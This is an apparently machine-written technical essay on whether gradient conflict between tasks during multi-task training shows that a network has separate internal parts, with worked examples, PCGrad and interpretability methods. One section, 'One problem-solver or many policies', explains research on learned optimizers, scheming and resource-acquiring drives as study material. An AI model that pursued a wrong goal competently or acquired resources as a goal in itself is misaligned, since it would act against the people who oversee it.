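# What gradient conflict during training does and does not show about a trained network's internal structure

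## What gradients measure, and what internal structure means

Multi-task learning means training one neural network on several tasks, such as translating a text and answering questions about it. A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network does a task badly. When tasks share weights, a step that helps one task often harms another. Researchers call this gradient conflict, and much of the literature on multi-task learning is about how to reduce it.

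If two tasks pull a network's weights in opposite directions during training, does the finished network contain two mechanisms or one? Some readers take frequent conflict as a sign that the network is a collection of task-specific parts rather than one general problem-solver. Others reply that conflict describes a step of learning, not the finished network. An intermediate view is that training history explains structure, but only if someone studies the history properly and checks the result inside the network. Choosing among these views requires care with terms, because different papers use "conflict", "interference" and "transfer" for different measurements.

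### The first-order rule

The usual multi-task network has a shared encoder, which turns every input into an internal representation, and a separate output layer for each task. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) compares this design with a newer one in which the tasks share every weight and a phrase at the start of the input names the task. Tasks can conflict only in shared weights, because an output layer used only for translation, for example, has no effect on the loss for question answering.

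Write θ for the shared weights and L_A(θ) for the loss on task A. The task gradient g_A is a list with one entry per weight, each entry giving the rate at which L_A rises as that weight increases. Together the entries point in the direction in which L_A rises fastest, so training on A moves the other way, from θ to θ − ηg_A, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. To find the effect on a second task B, multiply B's slope by the distance moved. Over a small enough step the slope barely changes, which gives

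L_B(θ − ηg_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η g_A·g_B

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the rule from the Taylor expansion of B's loss. In that paper, A and B can be single examples, tasks or entire datasets. *Recon* (2023) also writes out the approximation error, which shrinks faster than the step does.

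Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gave the definition that later papers follow, using the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths, so it has the same sign. The inner product is the same in either order, so if a small gradient step on loss A increases loss B, a small step on B also increases A.

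For example, a network with two shared weights might have gradients g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 2) at some point in training. Their inner product is −3 + 2 = −1 and their cosine is about −0.14, a mild conflict. With η = 0.1, a step on A alone lowers A's loss by about 1.0 and raises B's by about 0.1. Ordinary joint training adds the two gradients. The sum, (2, 3), has an inner product of 9 with g_A and 4 with g_B, so a joint step lowers both losses despite the conflict, A's by about 0.9 and B's by about 0.4.

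That changes if one gradient is much longer than the other. Scaling g_A by ten, to (30, 10), leaves the cosine at −0.14 but changes the sum to (29, 12). The inner product of that sum with g_B is −5, so a small joint step raises B's loss. Yu and colleagues describe conflicting gradients as "not detrimental on their own". They attribute the harm to a combination of conflict, a large difference in length, and high curvature. Curvature is the rate at which the slopes change. When it is high, the first-order rule can overstate the gain to the dominant task and understate the damage to the other.

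The cosine between two tasks' gradients is computed at one setting of the weights. Both gradients change with each training step, so a claim that two tasks "conflict" over a whole run needs a summary across steps. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) uses the conflict rate, which is the share of recorded steps at which the inner product of the gradients is negative. The cosine also depends on which weights are included in the calculation and on how the network is parameterized.

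### Conflict, interference and transfer

Interference is the actual harm that training on one task does to another during learning, whether or not it lasts. Conflict predicts harm from a small step, but interference can happen with hardly any conflict. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. Its mathematics score fell from 66.49 at the end of the mathematics stage to 57.66 after the two later stages. Yet in a separate run that mixed all four subjects, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero throughout.

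Averaging is part of the explanation. Some modules showed steady conflict and others steady agreement, and these can cancel in the total. Curvature is another part. Ding and colleagues write the damage that a later weight change δ does to task A as the sum of a first-order term, g_A·δ, where g_A is the gradient of A's loss, and a second term for the curvature of that loss along δ. Once training on A has converged, g_A is close to zero, so the first-order term is also close to zero for any later step of ordinary size. The weights then sit at the bottom of a valley, and moving up either side raises A's loss even though the first-order term predicts almost no change. A short return to mathematics training brought the score back to 66.04, so most of the interference was reversible.

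Transfer is a comparison between finished networks. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) defines it as a task's score on unseen data after joint training minus its score after training on that task alone. Transfer is positive if joint training gives the higher score and negative if it gives the lower one. A single joint run can produce both. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues (2022), joint training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, lowered the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical from 36.20 to 30.27, but raised the score from 61.25 to 64.98 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

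The literature often conflates these quantities. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define transfer as a positive inner product between the gradients of two examples at one moment, and interference as a negative one. These definitions suit their goal of designing an algorithm that learns from a changing stream of data. But they make "conflict brings interference" true by definition and leave open whether the final network is any worse. *ForkMerge* (2023) reports that conflict and negative transfer can each occur without the other. A final score can also hide a mix of helpful and harmful influences. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) measures the two separately, and reports some transfer even in the smallest network, which joint training made worse overall,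 and some interference even in the largest, which joint training improved.

### Weights, function and mechanism

We can describe a network by how its weights change during training, by the function it learns (which output it gives for each input), or by the mechanism that computes this function (which components do what, and which ones several tasks use). Gradients are part of the first description, and transfer scores are part of the second. Whether the network uses one mechanism or two is a question about the third.

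Suppose two networks can each add or subtract a pair of numbers, and a flag in the input selects the operation. The two-circuit network contains an adder, a subtractor and a switch. The one-circuit network has only an adder, and when the flag is set to subtraction, it reverses the sign of the second number before adding. Both give 9 for "7 plus 2" and 5 for "7 minus 2", and no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. The two-circuit network has separate parts, meaning distinct components that each serve one task and could be removed with little harm to the other task. The one-circuit network has a unified computation, meaning a single mechanism that both tasks use and that takes the task as an input.

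It is easy to mistake a description of gradients for a description of internal structure. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, interpret a positive cosine between two tasks' gradients as "shared mechanisms" and a negative one as competing demands. Across 27 tasks of predicting drug side effects, gradient similarity tracked the statistical correlation between the side effects at r = 0.94. This is good evidence that gradients carry information about how the tasks are related. But they calculated the side-effect correlation from the measured data, so the comparison did not examine the network's components. The cosine also depended on the choice of examples, and when two tasks had fewer than about 30% of their molecules in common, its relation to the side-effect correlation was lost in noise.

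Different measurements of the same model can give opposite impressions of how separate its subjects are. Ding and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on each subject and listed the neurons that changed most. For any two subjects, fewer than 19% of the neurons on either list were on both. But when they looked at the neurons most active while the model was working, the overlap between mathematics and question answering was 51.5%. Activity is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because a neuron can fire strongly during a task without the answer depending on it.

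Researchers intervene on a network to find out what its answer does depend on. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and measures what the network can no longer do. Removing the adder from the one-circuit network destroys both addition and subtraction, while removing it from the two-circuit network destroys only addition. Activation patching, as described in Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), overwrites some of the activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input. Patching the flag from "7 plus 2" into a run on "7 minus 2" changes the answer from 5 to 9. This locates the signal for the task, but it would not distinguish the two networks, because the switch in the two-circuit network responds to the flag just as the sign-reverser does in the one-circuit network. Distinguishing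 them would require intervening on the arithmetic itself.

The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, putting a component's normal activity into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient for a behaviour, and putting corrupted activity into a normal run tests whether it is necessary.

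*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) collects several known weaknesses of these methods. The result can depend on the value that replaces the original activity and on the score that measures the damage. A patch can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally does the work. Researchers have also found that they can remove many components of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with little loss in performance. This complicates any search for shared parts, because if a network has a spare adder, ablating the main one does no harm, and a component that two tasks share appears unused. Patching also takes a lot of computation because every component needs a fresh run, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out, while task gradients are a by-product of training.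 This may be one reason why people use gradients to study structure.

### One problem-solver or many policies

Whether computation is unified or separate is relevant to the safety of agents, which are systems that choose actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

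A goal-general optimizer meets a stronger condition because it uses the same search or planning process for whatever goal it receives. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", where changing the goal in the slot makes the same engine work towards the new goal. The alternative is a collection of task-specific policies, each a set of learned habits that produces good actions in one sort of situation. Carlsmith treats the difference as a spectrum and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle, since they can reason about an unfamiliar task but run much of daily life on habit and impulse.

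How varied the tasks are should affect which of these training produces. Hubinger and colleagues sketch the argument as a budget. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, N the number of situations that each need entirely different behaviour, and f(x) the cost of building a search process that contributes an amount x in every situation. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

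The first term, which is shared among the habits that training tunes directly, shrinks as N grows. Search contributes x every time, so varied environments favour search. The paper notes that this model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and it predicts that pressure for fast computation will have the opposite effect, favouring habits worked out in advance.

A goal-general optimizer and a collection of policies behave differently when given a new goal. Suppose an agent has learned to gather wood, build bridges and hunt, and is then asked to dam a stream. A goal-general optimizer can start planning the dam, provided it knows enough about wood and water. A collection of policies has no policy for building dams, and may build a bridge or flounder. The two also fail differently. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) distinguish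 incompetence in unfamiliar settings from competent pursuit of a wrong goal. They point out that for an agent that plans, a better model of the world is likely to reduce incompetence and can make the pursuit of a wrong goal more effective.

A network of either kind could also have a shared drive, which is an internal disposition towards some outcome, such as keeping options open, that guides behaviour under many different goals. Ngo and colleagues describe how such a drive might form. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until it becomes a goal in its own right. A planner without this drive would also gather resources, because it would work out for each goal that they are useful. It would behave differently from an agent with the drive only when resources are useless or in the way, because the agent with the drive would still collect them.

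*Searching for Goals*, a research post on an agent that plays the survival game Craftax, describes a small network that looks more like a collection of policies than a goal-general optimizer. The experimenters retrained copies of the agent on single goals, such as killing cows or making torches, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights were enough to make the original as good at the new goal as the retrained copy. These sets of weights were tied to particular goals, whereas a goal-general optimizer would have common goal weights that could be redirected to any goal. The method has a gap, though, because the weights that change most in retraining are not necessarily the ones the original agent relied on.

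Behaviour alone is a poor guide in such cases. Brown and Young (2026) ran more than 100 training sequences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* because the field lacks a principled account of how an agent's history shapes what it does in new environments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that looking inside a network would reveal its goal either. It asks how anyone could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious objection to inferring a precise goal from a network's internals, but a weaker objection to the claim that two tasks depend on the same component, which an ablation can test without identifying a goal.

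## The case that gradient conflict reveals separate internal parts

The inference from gradient conflict to separate parts combines ideas from machine learning and cognitive science, and no published author seems to argue all of it. The following reconstruction puts it in its strongest form:

1. When two tasks' gradients conflict, the tasks place competing demands on the weights they share.
2. Training relieves that competition by giving each task components of its own.
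3. Persistent conflict between two tasks therefore makes it less likely that the finished network handles both with a unified computation.

The first-order rule gives premise 1 a solid basis, since a small gradient step on one of two conflicting tasks raises the loss on the other. Conflict that remains after joint training has settled is stronger evidence of competition than conflict at a single step. The two gradients then sum to zero, so either both are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. If they are opposed, any small change to the shared weights that helps one task harms the other, to first order.

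Premise 2 has a precedent in research on the brain. Dobs and colleagues asked why people process faces and objects in separate brain areas. According to *A tale of two lexica*, a study of how networks represent words, they trained one network on faces and another of the same design on objects, and each did worse on the other's categories than the network trained on them. So the two tasks favour different features, which would be a reason for a single system to handle them separately. In the literature on language models, *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) describes the "functional-necessity view" as one of two camps. On this view, modularity arises to avoid interference between computations that a network learns at the same time.

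The earlier example of addition and subtraction shows why premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Suppose a network outputs ax + by for the numbers x and y, with a at 1 and b at 0. Training on addition raises b towards 1, and training on subtraction lowers it towards −1. If the network cannot use the flag that names the operation, joint training leaves b at 0 with the two gradients exactly opposed. A larger network can use the flag to learn a separate subtractor, or to reverse the sign of y for subtraction and keep a single adder. Either solution brings both losses to zero and ends the conflict. Competition therefore favours a computation that depends on the task, but separate components are only one way to get it.

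Persistent conflict is also evidence against completely separate parts, because tasks can conflict only in weights they share. Two tasks with no shared weights would have a gradient cosine of zero. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) analyzes this for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each input to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Its bound on the expected conflict between two tasks depends on how likely they are to select the same expert, and the bound falls as the number of experts grows relative to the number of tasks.

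Conflict that lasts to the end of training must come from weights that still affect both tasks. The argument is stronger if "persistent" means that conflict stays strong for a long time while the network's structure forms, then fades as the tasks separate. But conflict would also fade in a network that learned to reverse the sign of y, so fading alone does not show that the tasks have separated.

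### Gradient surgery

Designers were using gradients to decide which weights to share before "gradient conflict" had its standard definition. *Multi-task Learning with Gradient Guided Policy Specialization* (2017) first trained a single policy on all its tasks, without task identity as an input. It then computed each weight's gradient for every task and used the variance across tasks to decide whether the tasks should keep sharing that weight or each have their own version.

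Yu and colleagues, who saw conflict as a main cause of poor multi-task learning when gradient lengths are unequal and curvature is high, kept the weights shared and changed the gradients instead. Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), leaves two gradients alone if their inner product is zero or positive. If it is negative, PCGrad replaces the first gradient with

g_A − (g_A·g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

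where ‖g_B‖ is the length of g_B. This subtracts the part of g_A that points against g_B and leaves the part at right angles to it. PCGrad does the same to g_B, using the original g_A, and adds the results. With more than two tasks, it works through the others in random order.

In the earlier case, g_A = (30, 10) and g_B = (−1, 2), the longer gradient dominated, and a joint step raised B's loss. The inner product of the two gradients is −10 and the squared length of g_B is 5, so the projection adds 2g_B to g_A, giving (28, 14). The same operation turns g_B into (−0.7, 2.1). The new sum, (27.3, 16.1), has an inner product of 4.9 with g_B, compared with −5 for the plain sum, so a small step now lowers B's loss. It also lowers A's loss almost as much as before, since the inner product with g_A falls only from 990 to 980.

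Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm pushes, grasps and places objects. With PCGrad, one policy learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the fifty in the larger set. Without it, a shared policy learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set, whether or not it had a separate output layer for each task. Separate agents for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger.

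This is good evidence that competition between tasks was holding back learning. But it fits poorly with premise 2, because changing the update rule eased the competition while every task still used the same network. Separate parts might still have formed inside that network, but Yu and colleagues didn't look for them. In a closer study of two tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, the harmful combination of conflict and unequal gradient lengths was common until the policy began to learn the second task, and then became less frequent. The argument depends on conflict fading in this way, but a unified solution would also make it fade.

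In the same paper, Yu and colleagues compared shared and separate components more directly on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled pictures, which they divided into 20 classification tasks. Independent networks averaged 67.7% accuracy, and a single shared network trained with PCGrad reached 71%. A routing network, which can send different tasks through different modules, reached 74.7%, and adding PCGrad to its shared weights raised this to 77.5%. Separate modules helped, but they had not removed all the harmful competition between tasks, since PCGrad still improved accuracy.

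Later work returned to splitting the network. The search procedure in *Learning Conflict-Noticed Architecture for Multi-Task Learning* can switch to modules that serve only one task when gradients conflict. Like the 2017 method, it builds premise 2 into the algorithm. Engineers evidently find separation a useful remedy for conflict, but this doesn't show whether ordinary training produces separation on its own.

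### Gradients as a guide to how tasks are related

Zhang and Cheng came closer to this inference by arguing that researchers should interpret conflicts, not just remove them. They trained networks with the usual shared encoder to predict molecular properties such as toxicity. Every ten steps, they computed the cosine between each pair of task gradients in the encoder, and averaged the values over the last fifth of training. They compared each pair's average with the correlation between the two properties in the measured data.

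Across seven collections of molecules, the correlation between gradient similarity and label correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.94. When Zhang and Cheng reduced the share of molecules that tasks had in common, the correlation was below 0.25 at 30% overlap and 0.53 at 40%, and a fitted curve put the midpoint of the change at 29.7%. The exact threshold is less certain than the general effect. The paper describes this as an experiment on its drug side-effect data, which has 351 task pairs, but the detailed results cover only 66. Zhang and Cheng also acknowledge that label correlations become unreliable at low overlap, so some of the decline may come from that unreliability.

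They also checked whether gradient similarity predicts the benefit of joint training. For each of the 66 pairs of tasks in Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, they trained a model on each task alone and another on both. Gradient similarity correlated with the benefit at r = 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. This result is useful for choosing which tasks to train together, but it mostly compares stronger and weaker agreement. About 97% of task pairs in Tox21 had positive cosines, so there was little conflict to study. *ForkMerge* also found that gradient similarity doesn't always predict the benefit of joint training.

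Their panel of 21 kinases, a family of enzymes that many drugs target, is a better test of conflict. Chemists often design a drug to block one kinase and spare its relatives, and 112 of the 210 kinase pairs had negatively correlated labels. Gradient similarity still tracked the label correlations (r = 0.67). Opposed gradients can therefore reflect real opposition between tasks, which supports premise 1.

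However, label correlations are a poor guide to what happens inside the network. For example, one task might be to predict whether a molecule blocks an enzyme, and another whether it doesn't. The labels would be perfectly opposed, but a single detector could serve both tasks if the two output layers weighted it with opposite signs. Only ablation or patching could show whether a network has such a detector, and Zhang and Cheng used neither.

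When Zhang and Cheng grouped the toxicity tests by gradient similarity, two tests of the same hormone receptor fell into the same group. The word "mechanism" adds to the confusion here, because the mechanism these tests share is biological. A network might represent it once or learn two detectors for it. To check that the result wasn't an artefact of comparing gradients and labels from the same data, they also built artificial tasks with known relationships, and found a correlation of 0.63. This strengthens the claim that gradients reveal how tasks are related, but the known relationships were again between tasks, not parts of the network. In their list of limitations, they describe gradient alignment as a proxy for task relationships and warn that conflict may not always indicate harmful interference.

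### Conflict in robot training

If conflict reveals separate parts, it matters which network the conflict is in. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, measured it in agents trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward to help judge the actor's choices. On the Meta-World tasks, the lowest cosines between task gradients were lower for the critic than for the actor. They conclude that conflict arises mainly in learning to predict reward, and report no similar conflict in learning how to act.

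They also write that resolving gradient conflict "consistently improves the performance". Their results on the fifty-task set are more mixed:

| Training method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 63.3% |
| PCGrad | 59.7% |
| CAGrad, another way of combining conflicting gradients | 67.7% |
| FAMO, which adjusts the weight given to each task | 74.5% |
| Separate output layer for each task | 74.0% |
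| Joint training without a critic | 74.5% |

PCGrad did slightly worse than plain training, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. FAMO did much better, but it changes how much each task counts and never projects one gradient away from another, so its success may be due more to unequal gradient sizes than to opposed directions. On the ten-task set, none of PCGrad, CAGrad and FAMO clearly beat plain training. Removing the critic raised the success rate by about 11 points, which is the strongest sign that the critic was the bottleneck. Only FAMO and one specialized architecture did as well or better.

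Joshi and colleagues saw conflict mainly in the critic and little in the actor, which is a problem for the argument about internal parts. The critic is used only during training, so whether the finished agent is a general problem-solver or a collection of policies is a question about the actor. A critic's gradients can also conflict simply because different tasks give rewards on different scales, even if the tasks require much the same skill.

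The results for separate output layers don't support a general rule either. These layers raised success on the fifty manipulation tasks but lowered average progress from 80.4% to 73.2% on a set of easy obstacle courses for a four-legged robot.

### Conflict in particular modules of language models

Conflict in some parts of a network can cancel out agreement in others, so two studies from 2026 computed the cosine separately for each module of a language model, such as the attention block (which moves information between words) or the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in a given layer. If conflict is concentrated in particular modules, it might seem to show where the network's separate parts are.

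Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat. The gradients for the two tasks often conflicted, and the pattern of conflict differed between modules. Cai and colleagues therefore applied PCGrad within each module, so that conflict in one would not alter the update in another.

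The modular version raised the average benchmark score by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen, compared with simply mixing the two subjects. Most of that gain came from gradient surgery in general, because applying PCGrad to the whole model at once raised the scores by 4.2 and 3.8 points. With instruction following added as a third subject, the modular version beat the whole-model version by 2.3 points on Llama and 2.0 on Qwen. But on Qwen the whole-model version scored below simple mixing, so the modular version beat simple mixing by only 0.4 points.

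Cai and colleagues describe transformers as "inherently modular", but they take this from earlier research on what attention and MLP blocks do. They reason from modularity to uneven conflict, the reverse of the inference at issue. Their modules are also not task-specific, since an MLP block that stores facts may serve mathematics, chat and many other tasks.

One of their tests suggests that conflict matters most in components that every task uses. They excluded one type of module at a time from the surgery. Performance in both mathematics and chat dropped sharply when they excluded layer normalization, which rescales activity as it passes through the network, even though it has the fewest parameters of the types they tested.

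Ding and colleagues' model lost mathematical ability after training on question answering. They treat the pattern of gradient conflict across its modules "only as a hint" that interference is localized, because the measurement covers whole modules and describes gradients at a single moment. Zhang and Cheng's 30% threshold suggests another reason for caution. If something like it applied to language models, gradient cosines between mathematics problems and quiz questions would reveal little about how the tasks are related, because the two come from different datasets. Zhang and Cheng say that the threshold needs separate testing outside chemistry.

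What sets Ding and colleagues' study apart is that they went on to intervene on the weights. They scored each neuron in the MLP blocks on three things: how active it was in both subjects, how much the question-answering stage had changed it, and whether the weight changes for the two subjects pointed in opposite directions. They then undid the question-answering changes in the highest-scoring neurons, with no further training. With a budget of 1.3%, this recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while undoing the changes in a random selection of the same size made mathematics slightly worse. Leaving opposition out of the scoring cut the recovery to 9.6%. A larger rollback that included attention weights recovered 57.4%. These are results from single training runs, but they show that opposed changes help to locate the damage. (The opposition here is between accumulated weight changes,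 which are related to gradients but not the same thing.)

The damage was mostly in neurons that the subjects shared. Of the neurons that changed heavily in training on each of two subjects, 97% were also among the most active for both. That fits the point about mixture-of-experts layers, that tasks conflict where they use the same components.

The rollback also complicates premise 1. The question-answering stage had changed some neurons in a way that harmed mathematics, but undoing those changes at the 1.3% budget removed only 0.06 of the 1.8 points that the stage had added to the question-answering score. So even a conflict that does lasting damage may not mean that the two tasks need different values for the same weights.

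### Which premises have support

Most of this evidence supports premise 1. On Meta-World, one network learned more once PCGrad removed the opposed parts of the gradients. Zhang and Cheng's kinase results link opposed gradients to opposed tasks. Joshi and colleagues support the premise for the critic, and Cai and colleagues support it for particular modules of a language model. Ding and colleagues support a weaker version, in which the competition is real but sometimes avoidable.

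None of these studies directly supports premise 2, because none followed two conflicting tasks through ordinary training and then checked by ablation whether each task had acquired its own components. Separate parts can form, but research on how they form points to influences other than conflict. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, found clear specialization when they penalized the network for using many connections, but only modest specialization when they did not. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), the share of units specialized for one task was 74% with one activation function and 30% with another, on the same 11 tasks. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that specialization emerged only when features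 of the environment were separable, and mainly when resources were tightly limited.

Without premise 2, the conclusion in step 3 is also unsupported. The evidence on where conflict occurs counts against the simplest version of that conclusion, since tasks that still conflict late in training must still share some weights. To test the conclusion directly, researchers could record the conflict between many pairs of tasks throughout training, then ablate components of the finished network to see whether the pairs that conflicted most share the fewest components.

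## The case that gradient conflict describes only a training step

The opposing view is that gradient conflict describes only the next training step and does not show how many mechanisms the network contains. This view rests on four properties of gradients. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the weights. When joint training settles on a compromise between two tasks, their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Two gradients can oppose each other only in weights that both tasks use. Rewriting a network can change its gradients without changing anything it computes. Each property holds only under certain conditions, and readers can check all of them on networks with a few weights.

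### A gradient is local

A task gradient is the slope of one task's loss at the current weights, so it reliably predicts changes in that loss only for small steps. Evidence about mechanisms comes from much larger changes, such as removing a component or overwriting its activity, and the slope at one point may not predict their effects.

Two tasks can go from complete agreement to complete conflict while using the same unit throughout. Suppose a network has a single unit, which outputs an adjustable number c whatever the input. Task A's target is 1, task B's target is 3, and each loss is half the squared error, so the gradients are c − 1 and c − 3. If c starts at 0, the gradients are −1 and −3, so gradient descent on either task would increase c, and the cosine between them is +1. Once c passes 1, A's gradient becomes positive while B's is still negative, so the cosine switches to −1. Training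 on the summed loss stops at c = 2, where the gradients are 1 and −1.

Conflict depends on the targets as well as the weights. With this loss, a task's gradient is its error (its output minus its target) multiplied by the slope of its output. If an experimenter leaves c at 2 and changes B's target from 3 to 1.5, both errors are positive, both tasks push c down, and the conflict disappears, even though the network's weights, and therefore its mechanism, have not changed.

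Gradients do carry some information about structure. If a weight has a nonzero gradient for both tasks, then both losses respond to it, so the tasks share at least that weight. But by this reasoning, strong conflict would be a sign of sharing. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026), a study of how to choose which examples to label, compares exactly opposed gradients with exactly aligned ones. In both cases, the two tasks' gradients on an example lie along a single line in the space of weights, so both losses respond to the same combination of weights. The paper describes its result as strictly "sample-level" and "local", and relies on separate experiments to connect conflict with the usefulness of an example.

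The argument from locality is strongest against a gradient cosine measured at one moment of training. It doesn't rule out that a record of the whole run, which covers thousands of different weight settings, could contain a pattern that no single measurement shows.

### Opposition at the end of training

Conflict that remains once training has settled looked like the best evidence of lasting competition between tasks. At a true resting point, though, opposition is a matter of arithmetic. Ordinary joint training minimizes L_A + L_B. At a stationary point the slope of this sum is zero for every shared weight, so

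g_A + g_B = 0, and therefore g_B = −g_A

The cosine is therefore −1, or undefined if both gradients are zero. The derivation does not depend on which components the network has, so it applies whether the network has one mechanism or two.

A cosine of −1 at such a point does show that the weights are a compromise between the tasks, since each task's loss could still fall if the other task were absent. But the compromise may involve a mechanism that both tasks use, or only a stray weight connecting two otherwise separate mechanisms.

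The result requires exact gradients, computed on all the training data, but researchers usually estimate gradients from small random batches. Close to a stationary point, the true gradients may be much smaller than the sampling noise in these estimates.

It also needs a loss with no regularizer (an extra term that discourages large weights). Adding a penalty of 1.5c² to the one-unit network's loss makes training stop at c = 0.8, where the task gradients are −0.2 and −2.2. Both tasks push c upwards against the penalty, so the cosine between their gradients is +1.

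If training weights the tasks unequally, multiplying their losses by α and 1 − α, the gradients at a stationary point satisfy αg_A + (1 − α)g_B = 0. Their lengths can differ, but they still point in opposite directions. A point where some weighted average of the task gradients is zero is called "Pareto stationary". *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, its training method approaches such a point. With two tasks, the gradients at every Pareto stationary point have a cosine of −1 unless one of them is zero. So a method designed to balance competing tasks can work as intended and still end at complete conflict. PCGrad can also stop there, because removing the opposed part of each gradient leaves zero when the two are exactly opposed.

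With more than two tasks, the gradients still sum to zero, but no pair has to be exactly opposed. If T tasks have gradients of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(T − 1). This is −1 for two tasks, about −0.11 for ten and about −0.02 for fifty. The average conflict in the ten-task and fifty-task versions of Meta-World could therefore differ fivefold solely because of the number of tasks.

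The same arithmetic limits what a map of conflict across modules can show. If the summed gradient is zero for every weight, it is also zero within each attention block or MLP. Every module with nonzero task gradients therefore has a cosine of −1, and only the lengths of the gradients can distinguish modules. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses a looser condition, in which each block can weight the tasks differently, to describe where one of its block-by-block methods stops. Uneven maps such as those of Cai and colleagues can only come from a network that is still learning, from noise, or from a regularizer.

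Many networks never get close to a stationary point. *PiKE* (2025), a study of how to mix training data, reports that task gradients rarely conflict when large language models are trained and are mostly aligned or close to orthogonal. This may be because such models are still at the stage where c was below 1, when some changes would still improve every task. The paper also defines conflict more strictly than usual, by comparing each task's gradient with the gradient of the overall loss. Two gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.5 would not count as conflicting, since their sum has a positive inner product with each. Rare conflict in these models is therefore no better evidence of a unified computation than frequent conflict is of separate parts.

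### Conflict needs shared weights

If two tasks share no weights, their gradients have an inner product of exactly zero at every step of training, because each weight's entry is zero in one gradient or the other. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* uses this property to describe an ideal case in which each task converges as if the other were absent.

Conflict therefore proves that the tasks share at least one weight, but it doesn't show how many they share or what those weights do. An inner product of zero doesn't prove that the tasks share no weights. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an inner product of zero although both tasks depend on both weights, and in a very wide network two random gradients are close to orthogonal.

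Small networks can combine either kind of structure with either result:

| | Conflict at the end of training | No conflict at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Unified computation** | One shared unit has targets of 1 and 3 and settles at 2. The cosine is −1. | One shared unit settles at 2, which fits both tasks. Both gradients are zero. |
| **Separate parts** | Two disjoint subnetworks have a common output bias, which one task pulls up and the other pulls down. The cosine is −1. | Two disjoint subnetworks have no weights in common. The inner product is always zero. |

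The unified examples are unified only in the sense that a single unit produces the output for both tasks. In the example without conflict, task A uses the unit's output, c, directly and has a target of 2, while task B reverses the sign of c and has a target of −2. Although the targets are opposites, both gradients equal c − 2, so the tasks do not conflict at any point on the way to c = 2, where both losses reach zero.

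Task gradients can conflict even when a network has separate parts. Let the input x be −1 or 1, equally often. Task A's target is 2x + 1 and task B's is 5x + 3. A's subnetwork multiplies x by its own weight a, B's multiplies x by its own weight b, and the network adds the same bias s to both outputs. Joint training settles at a = 2, b = 5 and s = 2. Removing A's subnetwork eliminates A's response to x and leaves B's output unchanged, so the network has separate parts by the usual test. But task A's loss would be lowest with a bias of 1 and task B's with a bias of 3. The two tasks' gradients with respect to (a, b, s) are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

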